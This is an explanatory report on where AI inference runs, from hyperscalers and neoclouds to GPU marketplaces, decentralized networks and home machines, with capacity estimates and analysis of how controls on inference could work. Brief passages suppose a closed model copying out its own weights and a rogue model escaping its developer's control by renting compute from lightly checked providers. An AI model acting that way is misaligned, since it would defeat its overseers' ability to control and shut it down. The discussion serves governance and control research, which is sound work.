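# Where AI inference runs: large clouds, GPU rental markets and consumer hardware, and what the split means for controls on inference

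## Where does AI inference run, and why does ownership of the hardware matter?

AI inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs: a chatbot's reply, a block of code, the next step of a software agent. Training is the earlier process that creates the model. Training a leading model takes a very large data center and comes to an end, whereas inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and it can happen wherever there is suitable hardware. Both consume a great deal of computing power. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its capacity about evenly in 2025 between research and training on one side and inference on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates who buys, owns and uses AI chips, working from company disclosures and analysts' reports.)

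Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights. To answer a prompt, the software that runs the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then combines the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

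Nearly everything the developer paid for in training ends up in the weights. Someone with a copy needs only enough hardware and software to run the model, and much of that software is free. Because the weights can be copied, the same model can run in any number of places at once. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes those of its own. Anyone can download these open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the outputs, both directly and through large cloud companies that host the models for their own customers. A closed model like these can run outside the systems of its developer and those cloud companies only if someone leaks or steals the weights, or if the model itself copies them out.

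In practice, "enough hardware" means AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of AI development, explains that the calculations in training and inference can mostly run in parallel, which AI chips handle far more efficiently than ordinary processors. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia and others first developed for video games. Google designs its own type, the TPU. The calculation is the same whoever owns the chips, but their memory has to hold the model's weights, so a small model fits on a laptop and a very large one needs many chips linked together.

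### Five kinds of site

The largest data center owners are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the main public dataset on AI chip ownership, lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon is typical in that it rents AI chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also uses some for its own models and products. Epoch AI finds it "quite unclear" how the hyperscalers' chips divide between cloud customers, internal AI labs and products such as advertising systems. Meta has no cloud business. Outsiders therefore can't necessarily rent all the chips a hyperscaler owns.

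Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The best known, CoreWeave, started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power, and nine of the ten leading model providers as customers. Most neoclouds are much smaller. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100, with only ten to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States. Neoclouds grew because the hyperscalers had taken most of the advanced chips and start-ups could not get capacity quickly enough. They charge as much as 85% less than the hyperscalers. Their main product is bare metal rental, in which the customer rents whole servers and the customer, not the provider, controls the software on them.

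A GPU marketplace is a website that matches renters with chips owned by many hosts. On Vast.ai, for example, hosts range from professional data centers to hobbyists with a few gaming cards, and renters choose a machine by price and specifications. The company that runs the site sets the rules and can remove a host, but it doesn't own the machines.

Decentralized compute networks also match renters with providers and handle payment, but through a shared protocol instead of a company. The protocol often uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. On the Akash Network, a renter posts a description of the job, providers bid for it, and the blockchain records the agreement.

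Consumer hardware means the gaming cards, desktop computers and laptops that individuals own. Someone with a gaming PC can download an open-weight model and then run it without an account, a contract or an internet connection. The practice is common enough that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Testing inference at all system scales*, sets out separate test categories for machines that run open models "at your desk" and for portable devices that run small ones.

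These categories overlap. A gaming card is consumer hardware until its owner lists it on Vast.ai, when it becomes part of a marketplace. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, so a neocloud's server can reach the market as part of a hyperscaler's cloud. Knowing what each company in the chain does helps to identify who could stop a given piece of inference.

### Owner, landlord, reseller, runner

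Pam.ai sells AI agents that answer the phone at car dealerships. DeepInfra, a company that hosts models for other businesses, runs the underlying model for Pam.ai, according to Nvidia. When a driver calls to book a repair, Pam.ai's software sends a request to DeepInfra, whose servers run the model on it and send back the answer.

Whose servers are they? Arrangements vary from host to host, so take an imaginary one that rents everything. It has a contract with Microsoft. Microsoft, being short of its own chips, fills the contract with servers that it rents from a neocloud. The neocloud bought the chips but not the building, which it leases from a data center developer that supplies the power and cooling. Four companies now stand behind the driver's request, each in a different role:

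| Role | In this example | What the company could do to stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | The model host | Refuse the prompt, close Pam.ai's account or withdraw the model |
| Resells access | Microsoft | End the host's contract |
| Owns the chips | The neocloud | Take the servers back |
| Operates the data center | The developer | Cut the power |

The lower a party is in the table, the blunter its power to intervene and the less it knows about when to use it. The host can read the prompt and knows which model is answering it. Microsoft knows the host's name and how it pays. Under a bare metal contract, the neocloud can measure electricity and network traffic but can't see what its customer's customer is running. The landlord knows only that a tenant's racks are running.

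Many chains are shorter. Google designs its own chips, owns them, and runs its Gemini models on them. The person with the gaming PC fills every role alone, so a regulator has nobody else to contact. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the strongest models, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A company can also use its own hardware and rent some of it to others. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns large data centers for its own AI developer, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

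In its figures for who "owns" AI computing power, Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, never to the lab that uses them. It also assigns ownership informally, so some of the capacity it lists under a technology company may belong in part to a data center developer or to outside investors. Ownership figures can also understate a large firm's reach. Hyperscalers are the neoclouds' anchor customers, and for some neoclouds one or two customers bring in more than half of revenue, according to McKinsey. A rule about what hyperscalers may resell would therefore also apply to computing power they rent from neoclouds, in buildings and on servers that no hyperscaler owns.

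### Counting capacity in H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in power for a simple count to mean anything. Epoch AI's unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the H100, an Nvidia data center chip. The calculation takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second and divides it by the same figure for one H100:

H100e of a fleet = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

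A mixed fleet's total is the sum of the results for each chip type. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Anyone can compute the unit from sales estimates and a specification sheet. But it measures peak arithmetic, and inference is often limited by how fast the chip can read data from memory. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again each time the model generates a token. According to *The inference chip architecture map*, a newsletter piece on chip design by damnang2, the arithmetic units therefore sit mostly idle while they wait for data, and extra operations per second do not help.

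Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and performs the same number of operations per second, so both count as exactly 1 H100e. But the H200 has more memory and can read it faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, whereas the two would perform alike if arithmetic were the limit. The 43% gain in reading speed explains only part of that best-case result. The rest is probably because the larger memory lets the chip handle more requests together.

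Hosts get around the memory limit by batching, or handling requests together, so that one pass over the weights can serve many users. Total output goes up, but each user waits longer. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) compares results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack-scale system. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or about 161 for each user. With 1,536 at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. Even a single machine's inference capacity therefore depends on how many people share it and how long they are willing to wait.

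Links between chips also matter, because a large model spreads over several of them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. By arithmetic alone, Nvidia's GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, but Nexithon Technologies report that it has roughly 25 times an H100's capacity on the agent workloads in Li's model. Some of that advantage comes from the links alone. GB300 chips in linked groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

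These figures are modeled, but measurements point the same way. In a benchmark described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 sustained 57.5 agents at once and each H200, the better of the two older chips, sustained 1.4, a ratio of about 41. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, worldwide, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

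Counting chips in H100e probably misstates who holds inference capacity in two ways. Hyperscalers get most of the advanced chips, and if that holds for the newest generation, the count understates their share of the capacity to serve large models to many users. But the count also gives almost no weight to machines with little computing power and plenty of memory, such as high-end desktop computers, which may still run a sizable model well for one person. Shares in H100e therefore show fairly well who owns the world's AI chips, but less reliably who could run which models.

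### Does binding a few firms bind inference?

An inference control is any rule or action that limits who may run a model, which model they may run, or how much hardware they may use. Hardware seems easier to control than model weights, which are files that can be copied across borders in minutes while the original stays in place. Chips are expensive physical objects that need buildings and electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government could hope to reach most of that computing power by dealing with only a few companies, but that leaves open whether restricting those companies would be enough to control inference.

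A control's covered share is the fraction of total capacity that belongs to the firms it applies to. Even when this share is high, forbidden use can continue in two ways. It may go undetected on the covered firms' own hardware (leakage), which bare metal rental makes easier because the provider cannot see the software. It may also move to providers outside the control (displacement). The potential for displacement depends on how much uncovered capacity exists, whether it is for rent, and whether it can run the model in question.

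How much uncovered capacity matters also depends on what the control is for. A government that wants to limit the overall volume of AI work can tolerate a good deal of it, because the government can still influence roughly the share of the total that its controls cover. Keeping one particular model from running anywhere is much harder, because a single copy may need only one server and even a small percentage of the world's chips is a very large number.

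The hardest version of the second problem is a rogue model, an AI system that operates outside its developer's control and against the developer's wishes. It has already been trained, so limits on training come too late, and penalties that would deter a company may not deter it. It could use any of the five kinds of site, and even a slow or expensive provider would do if it accepted the model's payment or failed to notice it. The more the model tried to do, though, the more hardware it would need. One copy can run on too little hardware to show up in any statistics, but a million copies working at full speed would need a fleet on the scale of a large AI company's, and few owners have fleets that large.

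## How much capacity do the largest companies hold?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with computing power equal to about 20 million H100s (20 million H100e). According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of this capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is the obvious starting point for estimating how much capacity a control on a few large companies would cover, but it doesn't measure how much of their capacity outsiders can rent or how much runs inference.

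### From chip sales to owners

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates companies' holdings from sales. Nvidia made roughly two-thirds of the stock. Nvidia doesn't reveal how many chips each customer bought, but it tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the large cloud providers as a group, which excludes Meta. That share is usually about half. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among companies. For 2025 it assigns 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

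Estimating Meta's share takes considerable judgment. Analysts had put it at about 11% in 2024. If that share had held, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share.

The next step turns revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, Epoch AI multiplies their chip count by:

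(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, the correction adds 3% to 6%.

Other makers' chips are mostly easier to assign to owners. As far as anyone knows, Google kept all of its TPUs and Amazon kept all of its Trainium chips until the end of 2025. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies and, on thinner evidence, most of AMD's to Meta and Microsoft. The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing power in Nvidia chips but 71% of the world total, mostly because of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

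Nearly every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing total sales and each company's share from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range containing 90% of results. Google, for example, holds an estimated 5.0 million H100e, with a range of 4.3 to 5.9 million. An error in Nvidia's total sales would move every Nvidia customer's figure in the same direction, so the ranking of the companies is more certain than it looks from the individual estimates.

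Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the five hyperscalers. The table combines them with Epoch AI's estimates for other owners. The last row is the remainder of the 20 million.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
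| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies (legal purchases) | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for the hyperscalers' share vary. Network World reported "more than 60%" in April 2026. A newsletter from Epoch AI put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives "over 70%".

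A correction probably accounts for most of the difference. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) fixed an error that had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The fix removed about 1 million H100e from the world total but didn't change the hyperscalers' own holdings. The five companies' figures add up to about 14.25 million H100e, which is 68% of the old total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million. Epoch AI doesn't offer this explanation itself, but it is consistent with these figures.

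All of these shares are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because its data were not final. Its *Data Insights* entries through December 3, 2026 include newer sales figures but no newer ownership shares. The shares may have changed since the end of 2025, because the industry has sold many more chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the TPUs it makes with Google, equal to a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

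Some of those TPUs also shouldn't be counted as Google's. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects it to receive about 600,000 of the newest type during 2026. At 2.3 H100e each, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic may therefore already be one of the largest owners, though it owned almost no chips when Epoch AI took its snapshot.

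The world total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). These chips account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. The total leaves out gaming cards and ordinary computers, so 71% is a share of data center AI chips, not of all hardware that can run a model. It also includes chips that owners have retired, though Epoch AI expects these to matter little because the stock has grown so fast.

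It also counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### What the five companies rent out

Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers would have had no effect there. Excluding Meta reduces the hyperscalers' holdings from about 14.25 million H100e to 12 million, or 60% of the world total. Adding CoreWeave raises the share to about 64%.

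Even companies that rent out chips keep many for themselves. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that about half of its machine learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that this half includes capacity that runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's central guess is that Gemini uses about 35% of the cloud half. If so, outside customers were renting chips or running other developers' models on about a third of Google's fleet (1.6 million H100e).

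Replacing Google's 5 million with 1.6 million lowers the four hyperscalers' rentable capacity to about 8.6 million H100e, or 43% of the world total. This is an upper bound, because it counts every chip that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own as available to outsiders. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon also have internal AI labs and products, but there is no usable figure for how much capacity these take, so the estimate can't be refined further.

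The rental market seems less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia capacity that it can't assign to a specific owner. If they own half of the "everyone else" row, they and CoreWeave together would hold about 2.5 million H100e, which is an eighth of the world's AI chips but more than a fifth of those for rent. Their share of the rental market would be even higher if Microsoft and Amazon keep a lot of their capacity for themselves.

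Revenue is a rough check on how much capacity the largest companies hold. Customers spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, with 28% going to Amazon, 20% to Microsoft and 15% to Google, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Together that is 63%. But these figures include every kind of cloud service, from databases to file storage, and the large clouds' lead in those older services is weak evidence of their share of AI chip rentals.

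The companies that rent out computing capacity also change. During 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center (about 300,000 H100e) and part of a second one. Epoch AI notes that Meta may start selling some of its capacity too. A rule that named the cloud companies of 2025 would have been out of date within months because it left out SpaceX. SpaceX would have been covered if the rule had instead applied to any company renting out more than a certain amount of capacity.

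### CoreWeave and the owners below it

CoreWeave is the only neocloud whose fleet outsiders can estimate with much confidence, because it is a public company that sells little besides AI computing. It ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of active power. After that it published power figures but no chip counts, so Epoch AI estimated how much power each type of chip needs, assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and converted the megawatts into chips. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about 497,000 GPUs in operation, or 781,000 H100e. Chips waiting for power bring the total to about 852,000.

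As a test, Epoch AI calculated that a fleet of that size should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI has no comparable estimates for the other neoclouds, including Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Nscale. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. If the estimate refers to computing capacity, those 15 companies together held less than 0.85 million H100e, or under 57,000 each on average.

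This is hard to reconcile with the idea that neoclouds own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips, which would mean well over 1.5 million H100e. Both can be true only if a lot of capacity belongs to very small neoclouds or to ones outside the United States and Europe. Some of it probably does. Nvidia earned about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that foreign governments promote but companies usually own. It named Canada, Singapore, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom among the main locations. A regulator would have to identify these owners before it could regulate them.

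The rest of the capacity in the last row belongs to various owners. Some businesses buy their own chips to keep their data private. National laboratories use large GPU clusters for scientific computing as well as AI. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. The row also includes chips that owners rent out through marketplaces, which are small compared with any of the companies in the table.

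A US rule can't bind Chinese companies as it binds Microsoft. The chips they bought legally make up just over 5% of the world total, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta each own. About 400,000 H100e of this comes from Nvidia chips, and most of the rest from Huawei's. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Nvidia had recorded those chips as ordinary sales to other buyers, so they appear in the "everyone else" row. Counting them as Chinese would raise the Chinese share to between 6% and 13%.

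Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, reports that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and that 72% ended up in the United States. The 10% falls in the middle of the range that includes smuggling. The US figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71%, but it measures where the computing power is rather than who owns it. Hyperscalers have data centers in many countries, and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

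### From owners to users

Epoch AI also estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% range | Mainly runs on chips owned by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
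| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The ownership table already includes these chips, so adding the two tables together would count them twice.

The estimates vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had.

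For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5.0 million H100e and assumes that about 69% were running. It then guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the half that serves Google Cloud and 57% of the half that Google keeps for itself, or 46% overall:

5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Only the even split between cloud and internal use comes from Google. Meta publishes even less, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of how Meta divides its chips "pretty rough".

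The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if chips take one quarter to install, and about half if they take two. Epoch AI itself concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half.

The five hyperscalers own nearly all of this capacity. The exceptions are SpaceX's own data centers and the part of OpenAI's capacity that comes from CoreWeave. A government that wanted to limit how the leading developers run their models could therefore regulate these seven owners or the five developers themselves.

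The other half or more of the world's AI capacity is harder to describe. Hyperscalers use a lot of it to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. Epoch AI lists other likely uses, including work by smaller language model developers, inference on open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics. Controls on the five developers would not cover this work, even though hyperscalers own many of the chips that do it.

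### Why nobody has a census of inference

OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so roughly 0.87 million H100e served its users. This figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Since they all run inference, including them would raise the capacity that runs OpenAI's models for users by as much as half, to about 1.3 million H100e.

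Whether to count Microsoft's share as OpenAI's is partly a matter of accounting. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services and didn't pay for the chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received nothing from them. Under its arrangement with cloud partners, Anthropic instead pays for the computing, records all of the revenue and gives the partners a cut. So two customers can use very similar services, but only one customer's requests will count toward the developer's capacity. For a control on inference, who operates the chips matters more than who records the revenue. A developer may be unable to redirect the chips on which a cloud company hosts its model, so the instruction to stop would have to go to the cloud company.

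OpenAI's even split doesn't apply to other developers either. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, and OpenAI itself devoted a larger share to them in 2024. The split can change quickly because a company can use the same chips for research and inference. A developer can move chips from research to inference when a new product attracts more users than expected, and move them back when demand falls, so an inspector's count of the chips in each use might be out of date within days.

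Much inference also happens inside one company. When Meta uses a large model to rank the posts in a feed, it doesn't buy computing from a cloud provider or bill a customer. Meta and Google don't publish how much of their capacity goes to such systems, but analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that these systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

The world total for inference at the end of 2025 could be 5 million or 11 million H100e without contradicting any published figure. If the five leading developers all divided their capacity as OpenAI did, they would have used about 3 million H100e for inference. About 10 million more were running elsewhere, and nobody outside the companies concerned knows how much of that was inference.

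### Could token counts do better?

Counting the tokens that inference produces is an alternative to counting chips, but the published totals cover different things. Google and Microsoft have published totals for their own services. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models at many hosts, publishes counts for each model.

Google's figure includes its own products as well as the models it sells access to, so it captures some of the internal use that cloud sales miss. It leaves out customers who rent Google's chips to run their own models. Microsoft's figures for its model-hosting service also leave out such rentals, and they don't cover what OpenAI does on the servers it rents from Microsoft. OpenRouter's counts are useful for seeing which models developers choose, but they leave out companies that deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines.

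Adding the three together would therefore count some requests twice and miss most of the rest. For example, if a developer uses OpenRouter to reach a Gemini model, both OpenRouter and Google can count the same tokens.

Token counts are also a poor measure of computing power. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for every weight it uses, so a model that uses 70 billion weights needs ten times as much arithmetic per token as one that uses 7 billion. A search engine that writes billions of short summaries with a small model can use fewer chips than a coding service that processes a tenth as many tokens. Most counts also combine prompt tokens, which a chip can process all at once, with answer tokens, which it has to generate one after another.

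Even for the same model, the number of tokens a chip produces depends on batching. A large service with steady demand can keep its batches full, but someone running a private copy for one project usually can't. Token counts therefore overstate the large services' share of the hardware.

Token counts are still useful for tracking one company over time, if it keeps its method and mix of models roughly the same. They also reflect the pressure of demand on capacity, which chip counts don't measure. In research summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

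For enforcement, though, the main problem with these token totals is that each comes from a company that runs models for other people and meters their use for billing. A company that rents out bare metal servers bills by the hour and has no token counts to report. If a rogue model ran on rented servers, Epoch AI's ownership figures would include the servers in some cloud company's fleet, but no token total would include the model's tokens.

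## How do GPU marketplaces and decentralized networks work, and how large are they?

Marketplaces and decentralized networks probably hold less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. They matter for inference controls because strangers can rent this capacity quickly and with few checks. On one large marketplace, a renter needs an email address and $5. On some decentralized networks, nobody has to approve the renter.

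### A rental on Vast.ai

To rent out a computer's graphics cards on Vast.ai, the owner, or host, first creates an account, completes an identity check and signs a hosting agreement, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The host then installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's management program, and opens ports on the router so that renters can connect directly. Finally, the host publishes an offer with an hourly price and an end date. Vast.ai's software tests the machine and may label it "verified", which means only that the hardware is reliable and fast enough.

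The renter has much less to do. Vast.ai asks new customers for a verified email address and a deposit of at least $5, according to its guide *Sign up and rent your first GPU*. They can pay by credit card or in cryptocurrency. Vast.ai lists no identity check for renters, though its payment processors may do their own. The renter filters offers by chip, memory and price, picks one, and can be running software within minutes. A program can do all of this as well as a person can, and in *Rent GPUs*, Vast.ai advertises the service as a way for AI agents to buy their own computing power.

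The renter almost always gets a container, an isolated package of software that shares the host's operating system. The renter decides what goes into it, including which model to run. The host promises to keep the renter's data isolated and has no established way to message the renter.

The renter learns little about the host either, and only Vast.ai deals with both. In *Vast.ai*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that the site shows a machine's country but not the company behind it. They had to look up the IP address of their test machine, which was in Czechia, to guess who ran it.

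Vast.ai also holds money for both renters and hosts, so it could withhold money from either. Renters buy credit in advance, and the company deducts rental charges by the second, according to its *Billing* page. Hosts wait about two weeks for their first payout.

A renter can delete a rental at any time. Vast.ai's software stops it when the renter's credit runs out, and destroys the data if the renter has no card on file. Otherwise the contract runs until the offer's end date, which the host can extend but not bring forward. A rental on the cheapest type of contract is also paused when someone else bids more. A host can still physically shut off the machine early, but this breaks the agreement and lowers the host's reliability score.

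Other GPU rental companies also reserve the right to intervene. TensorDock, a similar marketplace, applies its acceptable-use rules to both hosts and renters. RunPod can suspend or close accounts that run forbidden workloads, according to a summary of its terms by ConductAtlas. A government that wanted to stop a particular rental would therefore know which company to contact, but the company might still struggle to find the rental because it doesn't necessarily know what its customers run on the machines.

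### The same rental on Akash

Unlike Vast.ai's marketplace, Akash has no company acting as an intermediary between hosts and renters, whom it calls providers and tenants. Akash owns no servers, and neither group needs anyone to approve an account, according to Plisio's *Akash Network Explained*. A tenant posts a job with a maximum price, providers bid for it, and the tenant chooses a bid, not necessarily the lowest. The blockchain records the result as a lease, and the provider runs the tenant's container much as a Vast.ai host would.

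Since March 2026, the protocol has used the tenant's money to buy AKT, the network's own cryptocurrency, on the open market. It then destroys the AKT and creates a second token, ACT, which has a fixed dollar value and can't be transferred. At settlement, the provider exchanges ACT for new AKT at the current price. The change was meant to make demand for computing raise demand for AKT, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which reports on research by the analysis firm Messari. No company holds the deposit, which is what matters for inference controls.

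The tenant can close the lease, and the provider controls the machine and can switch it off at any time. No company between them can cancel the lease. Holders of AKT can vote to change the network's rules, but that takes time. Voting on the new payment system began on March 6, and the change took effect on March 23.

| Step | Vast.ai | Akash |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting hosts | The company checks their identity | Anyone with suitable hardware can join |
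| Admitting renters | The company asks for an email address and a deposit | Nobody approves them |
| Matching | The company's website | An auction on the blockchain |
| Running the software | The renter's container on the host's machine | The tenant's container on the provider's machine |
| Holding the payment | The company | The protocol |
| Ending the rental early | Renter, host or company | Tenant or provider |

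Companies still play a part in Akash. Own Your Mind, which assessed how decentralized the network is, found that anyone with qualifying hardware can become a provider, but it also described a plan for the network to own chips in commercial data centers, where vetted operators would run them. The company Overclock Labs arranges much of the network's high-end supply. Providers also end up with AKT, the network's token, which most will want to sell, and companies such as Coinbase and Kraken run exchanges that list it. The website that tenants use to manage their leases is a weaker point of control, because Akash Network offers a version that they can run themselves.

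### Why is it hard to check a stranger's work?

On Vast.ai and Akash, customers rent machines and run models on them. On other services, the customer sends a prompt, and a stranger's computer runs the model and returns the text. The stranger can save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for, and the answer may still look plausible. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers have already documented paid services making false claims about models.

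Bitcoin, which also pays strangers for computing, avoids this problem. Its participants make a huge number of guesses to find a value that meets a certain condition, but anyone can check the winning value with one quick calculation. To check an answer from an AI model, however, the customer has to run the same model on the same prompt, which costs about as much as the original job and requires hardware the customer may not have.

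Running the model again can also give a misleading result, because two machines that both ran it correctly can produce different answers. Different chips, or different batches on the same chip, can round numbers slightly differently. A tiny difference can change which token is most likely, after which the answers diverge.

*DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the team behind a blockchain project, notes that signed receipts help with accounting but don't prove that the worker did the computation correctly. Cryptographic proofs could prove this, but they may require a lot of computation.

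Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read, and produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of what is running there. Akash has added the protected areas but was still developing its attestation tools in mid-2026, according to Simplify's *Akash Network*. Without attestation, the customer has to trust the provider's claim that the protection is on.

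### The Open Inference Market

Lin and Zhang propose a system called the Open Inference Market, which leaves most answers unchecked and instead tries to make cheating a losing bet. A job goes through these steps:

1. The worker (the machine's owner) publishes a signed quote with its hardware, models and price. The gateway, which hands out the jobs, tests the worker with questions whose answers it already knows.
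2. Before each job, the gateway signs a record of the price, the settings and a digest of the model's weights. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. The record also specifies which future random number will decide whether to audit the job.
3. The worker returns the answer, and both sides sign a receipt.
4. Only then does the random number become public. A formula combines it with the receipt to decide whether an auditor will check the job. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the gateway can't secretly choose whom to audit.
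5. If the formula selects the job, the auditor checks it, for example by running it again and comparing the answers.
6. The worker's pay stays locked for a set period, such as seven days. A worker who cheats and fails an audit loses all of its locked pay, including the pay for honest jobs.

Cheating on a job has no expected profit as long as:

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

Here p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit detects the cheating, B is any bond the worker paid on joining, E is the worker's locked pay, and g is the gain from cheating.

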